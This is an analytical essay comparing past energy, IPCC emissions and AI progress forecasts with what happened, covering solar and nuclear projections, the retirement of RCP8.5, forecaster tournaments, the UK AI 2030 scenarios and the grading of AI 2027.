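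The participants broadly agreed that the models of the time were built around supply. Such a model calculates the cheapest mix of power stations and fuels to meet a given demand. It represents technologies in detail but includes little about why people want energy, and it handles sudden falls in cost badly. One modeller recalled that authoritative reports in 2009 still forecast that offshore wind would remain expensive for some time. Researchers have since checked this type of model with hindcasts, which run it from a past date and compare the cheapest path with the real one.

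Experts disagreed about how much of this was a mistake. One climate policy researcher said that carbon capture had served mainly to delay regulation, and that by 2024 it was dealing with only 0.03% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. A modeller replied that it had been perfectly reasonable to expect it to work, because oil companies had used the equipment for years to push more oil out of the ground and it was "basically just pipes and compressors". A specialist in the technology thought the two were talking about different things, because the name covers many systems, some much closer to being ready than others. The modeller was nevertheless certain that his field was now repeating the pattern with plans to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

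Participants were similarly split over the models. One wanted to replace the complex models with simple spreadsheets that anyone could check, because their settings contain hidden value judgements. Another thought the cost-minimising models were fine if analysts used them to explore many futures instead of looking for a single best one.

Ten people who have just seen a list of misses will naturally find reasons for them, so their reasons are weak evidence about causes. Gharde and colleagues make a better argument, that the pattern of errors suggests a common bias towards options that left the existing economy alone. If the errors came only from the difficulty of judging technologies, some scenarios should have been too hopeful about each technology and others too gloomy. Instead, nearly all of them overrated carbon capture and underrated savings in demand. A common bias is plausible, but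 an event that none of the scenarios expected would produce the same pattern. When the economy shrinks, for example, every scenario that assumed steady growth will be too high, whoever paid for it. The bias explanation is most convincing for carbon capture and the missing low-demand futures, because no single shock can account for those errors.

### Solar and nuclear power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes global energy scenarios every year, so it has had many chances to correct itself. Some scenarios follow from current policies, and others work backwards from a goal such as limiting global warming. Lopez and colleagues compared three decades of these scenarios with what happened up to 2022. In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke reviews their results and finds that the policy-based scenarios projected the world's total energy demand well, apart from the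 dips during the financial crisis and the pandemic.

By contrast, the world installed far more solar power each year than even the goal-based scenarios included. Those scenarios describe what governments would have to do to meet a demanding target, so the set's range was too narrow even at its most ambitious end.

Nuclear power has produced less electricity than in any of the goal-based scenarios since 2010. This is weaker evidence against the set, because the policy-based scenarios may have included less nuclear power, so the outcome may still fall within the whole range. But it shows that the agency's picture of a successful energy transition had the wrong mix, with too much nuclear power and too little solar.

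The world added 605 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2025, according to IEA figures reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). According to RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*, this is roughly the yearly rate that the IEA's first net-zero scenario, published in 2021, did not reach until 2030.

The agency's 2025 scenarios nevertheless include one in which yearly solar additions stop growing. Under current policies, pv magazine reports, they stay at about their 2024 level and average 540 GW until 2035, mainly because power grids struggle to absorb more. Additions in 2025 were above that average, but one year doesn't refute it, and the agency's short-term forecast for 2025, which TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives as almost 600 GW, was nearly exact. Given the record, a planner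 should still want at least one scenario in which growth doesn't slow yet, even though the grid problem is real and growth has to slow at some point.

The nuclear shortfall may eventually shrink. Construction started on more than 12 GW of reactors in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*, but these reactors will take years to start producing power.

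### Misses that many teams share

In 1972, the year before the oil embargo, the US Department of the Interior forecast that the country would use 201 exajoules of energy in 2000. It actually used 105. The department had assumed that energy use would keep growing at 3.6% a year, as it had for two decades, but growth averaged a little over 1%. Compounded over 28 years, that difference made the forecast nearly twice the actual figure.

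Energy forecasters as a group overestimated future use, which is more troubling than an error in a single forecast. Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002) summarises a review by Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey of dozens of forecasts that the US Department of Energy had compiled in 1979. The forecasts for 2000 varied enormously, and actual use was at the very bottom of their range. Many of the forecasters were writing after the oil embargo, so they knew that prices could jump, but they didn't expect households and companies to respond by using energy so much more efficiently.

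If the dozens of forecasts had been independent guesses, some too high and some too low, about half should have been below the outcome. Almost none were, and the same is true of the British demand scenarios of the 2000s. Scenario teams read the same reports, use similar models and worry about the same things. They also borrow directly from each other. For example, the Birmingham modellers took their high demand from the government and their low demand from its critics. Eighty scenarios may therefore contain little more information about the possible range than a handful would. For the same reason, an organisation learns less than it might think from finding that its AI scenarios agree with everyone else's.

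Combining sets from different teams can still help, as it did for the British exercises of the 1970s and 1980s. The benefit seems to depend on whether some teams are trying to show that the others are wrong. The low-energy scenarios of that period came from people who objected to the official forecast, and Red came from a team that deliberately avoided extending past economic trends. These are only two cases. Critics of official forecasts are also often wrong, but including their scenarios can improve a set even if they are right only occasionally.

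Shifting a whole range to offset past errors can make it less accurate. Kaack and colleagues moved each reference case in the American outlooks to allow for the typical past error, and the projections got worse for 16 of the 18 quantities. The agency's coal price projections, for example, were too high for many years and then too low for many years, so a planner who had corrected for the first run of errors would have made the second run worse. For solar power, the correction would have helped for a long time, because the errors stayed in the same direction. Nobody could have known in advance whether the direction would change, so it is safer to widen the range at both ends than to move its centre.

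## How climate emissions scenarios compared with what happened

Climate researchers study the coming century by running their models on a set of emissions scenarios, which describe how much carbon dioxide people might emit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, has used four generations of these scenarios since 1990. Their record on total world emissions is much better than the record of the energy scenarios. They did worse on individual regions and economic growth, and many critics think the highest scenario was too extreme.

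### Four generations of scenarios

The first set, from 1990, had four scenarios, two of which assumed that governments would act to limit emissions. The second set followed in 1992. The third, in 2000, used storylines about whether countries would cooperate and whether they would put economic growth or the environment first. The instructions for the second and third sets ruled out new climate policies, so low emissions in those scenarios had to come from other causes, such as better technology.

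The fourth generation has two parts. The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), from the early 2010s, are four paths for greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. Each is numbered by how much it would change the Earth's energy balance by 2100, in watts per square metre, and the highest is RCP8.5. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), from 2017, add five storylines about population, economic growth and technology. The successor to RCP8.5, called SSP5-8.5, combines the fifth storyline with the same 8.5 watts per square metre.

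### The world total

*An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions for IPCC reports* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) compared all four generations of scenarios with actual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry up to 2018. World emissions grew by about 1.7% a year from 1990 and stayed well inside the ranges of the second, third and fourth generations.

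After 2000, actual emissions rose slightly above the range of the 1990 set. The highest scenario in that set was a middle path, and the set had no scenario for a world that burned fossil fuels faster. The later sets all added one.

Emissions grew quickly from 1999 to 2012, and the high scenarios soon looked necessary. Several researchers argued that even the top of the range was too low, although other critics had complained that the scenarios exaggerated future emissions. Growth slowed from 2013, and emissions moved back towards the middle of the ranges. As with American coal prices, an upward shift of the whole range after the fast years would have come just before growth slowed.

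The three hits all concern the same emissions over overlapping years. The test was easier for the newer scenarios, because the SSPs start in 2005 and there was little time for them to prove wrong. The 1992 set is more impressive because it was tested over more than 25 years.

### Errors that cancel

The scenarios matched regional emissions much less well than global emissions. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, emissions grew more slowly than in most scenarios. They were at the low end of the 1992 range, and below the ranges of the 2000 set and of the SSPs without new climate policy. In the rest of the world, emissions grew faster than in any scenario in the 1992 or 2000 sets, and were near the top of the SSP range. The overestimates for the OECD offset the underestimates for the rest of the world, so the global totals were about right.

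Fast growth in China and India explains part of the regional error. Rich countries also moved some of their industry abroad, and emissions count towards the country where goods are made. If they counted where goods are consumed instead, the average person in the United States or the European Union would be responsible for well over a tonne more carbon dioxide a year. Pedersen and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the error this shift in industry explains.

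Errors can also cancel between drivers. Researchers often break emissions down with the Kaya identity, named after the economist Yoichi Kaya:

emissions = population × income per person × energy used per dollar of income × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

Suppose a scenario set has income per person rising by 30–50% and energy per dollar falling by 25–35%, while population and the mix of fuels don't change. Emissions then range from about 0.85 times their starting level (1.30 × 0.65) to about 1.13 times (1.50 × 0.75). If income rises by only 15% and energy per dollar falls by only 15%, both drivers are far outside their ranges, but emissions end up at 0.98 times the starting level (1.15 × 0.85), almost exactly in the middle of the emissions range.

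The set would have done worse if it had been wrong about only one driver. If income had risen by 40%, the middle of the set's income range, and energy per dollar had still fallen by only 15%, emissions would have been 1.19 times the starting level, above the top of the set's emissions range.

Errors like these can cancel by definition rather than by luck. Energy per dollar is energy use divided by income, so if income is lower than projected but energy use is as projected, energy per dollar will be higher than projected by exactly enough to offset the error in income.

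How much the hidden errors matter depends on what the scenarios are used for. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a climate model gives much the same warming wherever it was emitted. But a company planning power stations in India needs the regional figure, which the older scenarios got wrong. Similarly, a set of AI scenarios might be right about total spending on AI while greatly overestimating the number of users and underestimating what each one pays.

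Pedersen and colleagues warn that scenarios can be right for the wrong reasons, and that their good record is little proof that they will perform as well in future. The energy mix is another example. In the 1992 scenarios, energy from sources other than fossil fuels grew by between 2.8% and 4.9% a year. It actually grew by 1.7%, so every scenario overestimated the growth that climate policy tries to bring about. None of the four generations of scenarios explicitly dealt with sudden crises, so they were also too narrow in the kinds of events they covered, however well they bracketed total emissions.

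### Slower economic growth than expected

Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, used the Kaya identity to find which drivers of emissions had been projected wrongly. They looked only at baseline scenarios, which leave out climate policy. From 2005 to 2017, carbon dioxide emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83% of the baselines behind the IPCC's 2014 report and 73% of the SSP baselines.

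This is consistent with the finding that emissions stayed inside the range, because emissions can be within the range and still be lower than in most of the scenarios. Burgess and colleagues also studied a shorter period that began just before the 2008 financial crisis. Pedersen and colleagues likewise found recent emissions near the bottom of the SSP baselines.

Emissions were lower than the baselines projected mainly because incomes grew more slowly than expected, rather than because of climate policy, which the baselines left out. Every SSP baseline overestimated growth in income per person in every region of the world. The SSPs took their economic growth up to 2018 largely from International Monetary Fund forecasts, so five very different storylines shared much the same short-term forecast and its errors.

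The financial crisis explains only part of the error. When Burgess and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the error almost disappeared in rich countries but hardly changed in most developing regions. For those regions, they point to events such as the Arab Spring, the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's inflation crisis. Economic forecasts tend to be too high on average, partly because bad years are usually further below the trend than good years are above it.

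It is harder to say whether incomes will stay below the scenarios. Burgess and colleagues think they are unlikely to catch up by 2040 but could do so by 2100. Some economists in a survey they cite expected growth fast enough to overtake even the highest baseline. Others expect ageing populations and debt to hold growth down. *Multidecadal dynamics project slow 21st-century economic growth and income convergence* (Burgess, Langendorf and Moyer, 2023) describes a pattern in which growth speeds up and then slows as a region becomes richer. Because experts disagree this much, it is sensible to include a wider range of growth rates, not just lower ones, as the 2020 study recommends.

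### The 2026 redesign

Every six or seven years, climate modelling centres run the same scenarios so that researchers can compare the results. In April 2026, the group that designs the scenarios published a new set of seven. The set has to be small because the runs need a lot of computing. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, write that the set should cover a wide range of plausible emissions, meaning those with a non-negligible chance of happening. They judge that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", because renewable energy is cheaper, countries have begun to adopt climate policies, and recent emissions have grown slowly.

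In the new top scenario, High, governments abandon climate policies, nationalism hinders cooperation, and renewable energy gets cheaper more slowly than before. Emissions in 2100 are about a third above today's. Medium continues the policies in force in 2025, and Very Low cuts emissions as fast as the designers think feasible. Three of the seven scenarios change course partway. One, High-to-Low, roughly follows High until mid-century and then cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2100.

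The scenario designers give no probabilities because they think the methods for calculating them depend on judgements that many researchers don't share. But they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between, and they acknowledge that the future might fall outside the range.

In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the old and new sets through the same simple climate model. In the new set, warming by 2100 ranges from 1.6°C to 3.3°C above the 1850–1900 average. That range is about half as wide as the old set's, which ran from 1.5°C to 4.7°C. In the new High scenario, the world emits about 3,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, half as much as in the old SSP5-8.5 scenario.

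In the old set's lowest scenario, emissions started to fall rapidly in 2020. That did not happen, so the bottom of the range rose, and the new set no longer has a scenario that keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century. This change follows almost directly from the emissions record, while lowering the top of the range required much more judgement about technology and politics.

Some narrowing of the range is reasonable, because fewer years remain before 2100 for emissions to diverge. The slow growth in emissions since 2013 would be a poor reason by itself, since it has lasted no longer than the fast growth of 1999–2012, which led people to think the old range was too low. The fall in the cost of solar and wind power is a better reason, because the knowledge of how to make cheap solar panels is unlikely to be lost. But the new range may still be too narrow, because emissions also depend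 on 75 years of politics and technology, and the designers' warning about futures outside the range should be taken literally.

### The climate's response

The range from 1.6°C to 3.3°C is also much narrower than the range of possible temperatures, because its ends are the middle estimates for the lowest and highest scenarios. The emissions in each scenario could cause more or less warming than its middle estimate. Researchers don't know exactly how strongly the climate reacts to greenhouse gases, or how much carbon dioxide the land and oceans will continue to absorb.

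For the High scenario, Hausfather found that 90% of the model runs gave between 2.6°C and 4.4°C of warming in 2100. That 1.8°C range is wider than the 1.7°C gap between the middle estimates for the lowest and highest scenarios. Someone who designs a sea wall for 3.3°C as the worst case has allowed for uncertainty about emissions but not about how the climate responds to them.

Stopping at 2100 is also arbitrary. Warming in the High scenario continues after that and, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*, by about 2150 reaches the level previously projected for 2100. In Hausfather's runs, warming in High has about a 60% chance of passing 4°C by 2150.

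Earlier rounds of modelling left out part of this uncertainty because they gave every climate model the same carbon dioxide concentrations, instead of having each model calculate how much of the emitted gas would stay in the air. Most of the new runs will start from emissions if the model can do that calculation. The new set may therefore produce a wider spread of temperatures for each scenario, even though its range of emissions is narrower.

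### The dispute over RCP8.5

The new set also settled an old argument about the top scenario, though the two sides disagree about what the decision means. In May 2026, US president Donald Trump posted that the UN's climate committee, the IPCC, had just admitted that its RCP8.5 projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather reply in *Factcheck* (2026) that the IPCC neither developed the scenario nor made that admission. Gavin Schmidt describes the change in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) as a normal update, like those before every previous round of modelling.

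Supporters of RCP8.5 regard it as a useful stress test that events and policy overtook. Its developers wanted a high case, around the 90th percentile of the baselines available at the time. When it was published in 2011, world emissions had risen by 30% and coal use by nearly 50% over the previous decade, and clean energy was still expensive in most countries. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, and over the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5. Chris Smith, who helped design the 2026 set, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was plausible in 2010 and that the world has since made it implausible by slowing emissions growth. King (2026), in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, also credits climate action.

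Critics reply that the scenario was never very plausible. It needed coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, and in 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world has that much recoverable coal.

Critics also object to how people used RCP8.5. Many studies called it "business as usual", as if it showed where the world was heading without climate action. According to Burgess and colleagues, the 2018 US National Climate Assessment and a 2019 IPCC report on the oceans avoided the phrase but still used RCP8.5 as the reference for comparison with a lower scenario. This makes the benefits of cutting emissions look too large. Liebreich points out in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox* that a US assessment put a price on climate action by comparing RCP8.5, with 12.3 billion people in 2100, with RCP4.5, which has 8.7 billion. Some of the difference in costs would therefore come from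 the extra 3.6 billion people exposed to the damage rather than from climate policy.

In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster think both sides are partly right, and estimate how much each explanation accounts for. Current policies put the world on course for about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, 1.7°C less than in RCP8.5. But the average baseline in the scientific literature reached only about 3.5°C, so they credit policy and technology with about 0.7°C of the difference. The other 1.0°C is the gap between that average baseline and RCP8.5, an extreme baseline that was never likely to happen.

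The split is rough, because nobody knows what emissions would have been without the progress of the past decade. The averaged baselines come from a database published in 2022, and some already included cheaper clean energy. The 0.7°C figure may therefore be too low, but it is still a better estimate of progress than the full 1.7°C.

RCP8.5 was defensible as the top of a range, but not as a description of the world without climate policy. Dropping the "business as usual" label would have helped, though Schmidt, writing as Gavin (2020) in *BAU wow wow*, didn't think the change very substantive. The label mattered because studies often compared just one high and one low scenario, and readers could easily mistake the high one for the expected future. The two US and IPCC reports show that this can happen even without the label.

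Adding a clear reference scenario seems a better remedy than narrowing the set, which would have avoided some of these misleading comparisons but given less warning while emissions were growing fast. The 2026 set includes Medium as a reference, so researchers can compare stronger policies with current ones. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is not business as usual and that Medium is not a forecast of the most likely outcome.

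## How AI forecasts and scenarios compared with what happened

Most AI scenario sets describe 2030 or later, so nobody can score them as fully as the energy and climate sets. But forecasters have made numerical predictions about AI progress for several years, and many of the target dates have passed. They mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities and AI companies' revenue would grow. Their predictions about jobs were more accurate, and some forecasters overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research.

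### A forecasting tournament from 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics to 169 people. They were a mix of experts in these subjects and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that now have answers.

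The clearest AI results come from four of them. Three were about language models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The two groups gave these probabilities to what then happened:

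| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These figures can be compared with the ranges in quiz studies if we assume that each is the chance the group gave to a result at least that good. An 80% range leaves out a 10% chance at each end. The superforecasters' ranges would have missed three of the four results, each time because AI did better than expected, and the experts' ranges would have missed only the olympiad. But four results are very few, and they all depended on how quickly language models improved.

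The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000. General caution about new technology therefore evidently doesn't explain their record on AI.

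Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. In both groups, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat the rule. Accuracy on these short-term questions was also unrelated to people's views of the long-term risks, so an organisation can't use this record to decide whose forecasts for 2050 to trust.

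### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

The institute runs a three-year panel, LEAP, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Todd (2026), a panellist, checked his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

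In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panellists expected less. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, a level Todd had expected around 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average forecast. AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

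Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the slower trend and the faster one, and the faster one continued. He also treated scores as if they rose by equal steps. A benchmark score that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled, and if it keeps doubling at the same pace it will go through 8%, 16% and 32% to 64%. Someone who adds two points each time would expect 12% at that stage. (The doubling has to stop as the score nears 100%.)

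Todd gave five ranges with his forecasts. Three contain the outcome so far, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. This count could change, because some of the ranges are for the end of 2026. Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some interest in finding that others were too cautious. But anyone can check the benchmark scores, and he includes his own forecasts among the failures he reports.

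The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve such a problem by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

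A record compiled in 2026 will contain too many events that happened sooner than forecast, because a question about when something will happen can be settled early only if it happens early. If AI had made no progress in mathematics, the forecasts of 2040 and 2054 couldn't have been shown to be too early until those years had passed. Questions with a fixed date, such as the FrontierMath score at the end of 2026, don't have this problem, and forecasts on several of those were also too low.

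Forecasters have since raised their expectations, though possibly not by enough. In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, on a test by the research organisation METR that measures tasks by the time a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd had forecast six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and thought in October that this was on track. If he is right, the panel will have raised its forecasts by too little, just as the finance chiefs widened their ranges by too little after a miss.

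The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel what share of panellists would later choose each of three scenarios, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. Someone certain of rapid progress who expected a quarter of the panel to disagree would therefore answer 75% for that scenario, not 100%. The institute at first reported the answers as probabilities. The comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show that it corrected this after a blogger, titotal, explained the error.

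### Forecasts that were about right or too fast

One-year forecasts have done much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked a survey's forecasts for five benchmarks. The median forecast was about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and fairly close on two others. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, it was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had based their Cybench forecasts on how hard the test looked instead of extending the existing trend.

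Forecasters were about right on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, but Todd and most of the panel were far too low for the end of 2026. The two surveys had different respondents, so they don't allow a clean comparison of one-year and two-year forecasts. Still, they suggest that a good record over one year is little reason to draw a narrow range for 2030.

According to Todd, AI company leaders erred slightly in the opposite direction, and things they said would happen within six months took six to 18 months. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. It has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. These predictions are of particular events rather than ranges, so the misses don't show how wide a range would have had to be to include what happened.

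Forecasters can also correctly predict how fast AI will advance but misjudge who will benefit. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would fade. Many of the essay's conclusions about competition between countries depend on this prediction.

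### The UK scenarios for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science, or GO-Science, wrote its first AI scenarios for a summit in November 2023 and published them in April 2025. A companion paper, GO-Science (2023), dates the research to April through September 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) used five drivers, which were capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. Each had two extremes, giving 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and experts voted to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting.

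The scenarios describe 2030, so the question for now is whether events are heading towards the range, towards its edge or past it.

AI capability has already passed the lowest scenario, AI Disappoints, in which AI in 2030 still struggles with multi-step tasks such as complex reasoning and usually needs close human oversight. According to the Government Office for Science's 2026 edition, the length of software task that AI could complete about half the time rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. Unless AI gets worse, its capability in 2030 will be above the lowest scenario.

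AI capability has not exceeded the top of the range so far. In one of the two highest scenarios, developers build highly autonomous AI agents only after a breakthrough in the late 2020s. Agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little human help were in use by 2026. In the other, a large company launches a system near 2030 that completes almost any task without special training and may be able to improve itself. It is too early to know whether AI will fall short of that by 2030, match it or exceed it. But capability is already near the upper end of the range with four years left, so the set leaves much less room above the present than it did in 2023.

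Access to AI has turned out within the range the scenarios covered, but in a combination none of them described. In one of the two scenarios with the most capable AI, open-source developers lead the field, and in the other they are far behind. According to the 2026 edition, closed systems actually lead, and open models match them about three months later. A policy that assumes a few companies control the best AI would work for about three months, until open models catch up.

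The scenarios also list turning points in 2025 that could lead to each future, which can now be checked. In one, war disrupts the supply of advanced chips. In another, a shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow, specialised systems. Neither happened. The largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and the leading systems became more general. In a third scenario, AI products from authoritarian states went on sale around the world. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost far less to train than its Western competitors' models, and China has since led in open models.

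The set included "wildcards", outcomes that GO-Science considered possible but unlikely by 2030. In one, Global Dissonance, countries impose export controls, build their own chip industries and neglect safety as they race to develop AI. Much of this was visible by 2026. The later edition describes export controls as a key lever, heavy spending on domestic chip production, and a shift in US policy from safety towards growth. Some of these trends had started before 2023, so for those the office was judging only how far they would go.

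All five scenarios have low or middling global cooperation, scoring one to three out of five, and events so far are within that range. Close cooperation between countries before 2030 would be outside it. The office also deliberately left out largely favourable futures, to give policymakers difficult problems to solve. That choice is reasonable for testing policies, but it means the set was never meant to cover the whole range of possibilities.

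The biggest gap was in how the set treated jobs. The 2023 scenarios combined job losses and how widely people use AI in a single driver. In the scenario with very capable AI and little use of it, unsafe open-source systems cause the low use. In the one where very capable AI eliminates few jobs, nearly everyone uses it. By 2026, AI was very capable, but only about one UK firm in four used it, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms did. No scenario had very capable AI and such limited use without the open-source disaster. The level of use was well within the set's range, but the set was too narrow in the kinds of future it covered.

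The office corrected this in 2026 by making labour displacement a sixth driver. It also added a scenario in which very capable AI leaves most people in work, and rewrote the lowest scenario because AI was unlikely to "conclusively disappoint". It kept the original drivers largely unchanged, which seems right because they include nearly everything that has mattered so far. The drivers' levels and combinations became outdated much faster, and the office replaced the scenario set 14 months after publishing it.

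### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows one leading AI company, month by month, until AI automates its own development and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. It describes a single path, with no range, until it splits into two endings late in the story, so the authors measured how fast events were moving along that path. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October, so the increase took about six months instead of about two, a third of the predicted pace.

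The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) does this for 15 numerical predictions. Some of the main comparisons, with later ones from Todd, are:

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Slower |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly faster |
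| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Much faster |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among US companies | Outside |
| Length of coding task at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | About three working weeks | About six hours, if Todd's forecast holds | Probably much slower |
| AI far more capable than people | During 2027 | | Too early to judge |

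The authors estimated that the overall pace in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's. They averaged the 15 predictions by category so that the seven about computing power wouldn't dominate the result. A plain average of the individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%.

At 65% of the pace, the events of 2027 would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 70–90%, they would start between about March and October 2027. The authors also expect computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future. After adjusting for this, their February estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

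Events that move at 80% of this scenario's pace can fall far behind it because the scenario speeds up. In early 2026, the length of coding task that AI could handle matched one version of the scenario's predicted path. That path then rises to three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. If AI could handle only six-hour tasks by then, it would be at a twentieth of the predicted length, even though its progress over the year would have been fast by ordinary standards.

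The forecasters graded their own predictions, and some of the qualitative ones were easy. They acknowledge this about their description of how companies train models, which was already true when they published it. They were right that the first general-purpose agents would struggle to find users while coding agents spread quickly. A more important difference from the scenario is that the race between companies is close. Much of the plot depends on one company being months ahead. With rivals right behind it, that company would have less time to pause if it found a safety problem.

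Todd points out that AI 2027 described the path its authors thought most likely, even though they expected the main events, on balance, to come later. Both can be true when the possible dates have a long tail. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% over the decades after that. Then 2027 is the most likely single year, but the event has an 80% chance of coming later. A planner who used AI 2027 alone would therefore have planned around dates that its authors thought were probably too early.

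The authors moved their own dates later during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved their median for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task about a year and a half earlier. An organisation that had pushed back the dates in all its scenarios at the end of 2025 would have had to bring them forward again within months.

A detailed story can still be a good guide to the kinds of things that will happen. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, wrote a similar account of the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. The blog's author helped write AI 2027, so this is not an independent assessment. One success is also weak evidence that such stories usually succeed.

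### Jobs and the pace of AI research

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and there haven't been any. Hiring has slowed more sharply for entry-level jobs and jobs more exposed to AI than for other jobs, according to the Government Office for Science, but there is little solid evidence that AI is the cause.

The forecasters may have been right about jobs partly because two errors cancelled, as in the climate scenarios. They expected AI to be much less capable than it is. Had they known that it would be solving famous mathematics problems by 2026, many would presumably have wrongly predicted more job losses. A scenario set can make a similar mistake by including mass unemployment in every future with very capable AI.

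Some well-known forecasts predicted job losses much too early. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, a piece in the conservative outlet Townhall, Bolt (2026) reports that Hinton now admits his job predictions were wrong. This is one forecast about one profession, but many people used radiology as their standard example of a job that AI would take.

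AI has also sped up AI research by less than AI 2027 forecast. In the scenario, AI makes the software side of this research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February 2026, the scenario's authors judged progress towards this to be behind schedule. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when they wrote the scenario, partly because a randomised trial by METR found that open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as their original estimate for the scenario's start. A comment on the blog Second Thoughts explains that the low grade comes mostly from this corrected starting point and is little evidence of how much the speedup has grown since.

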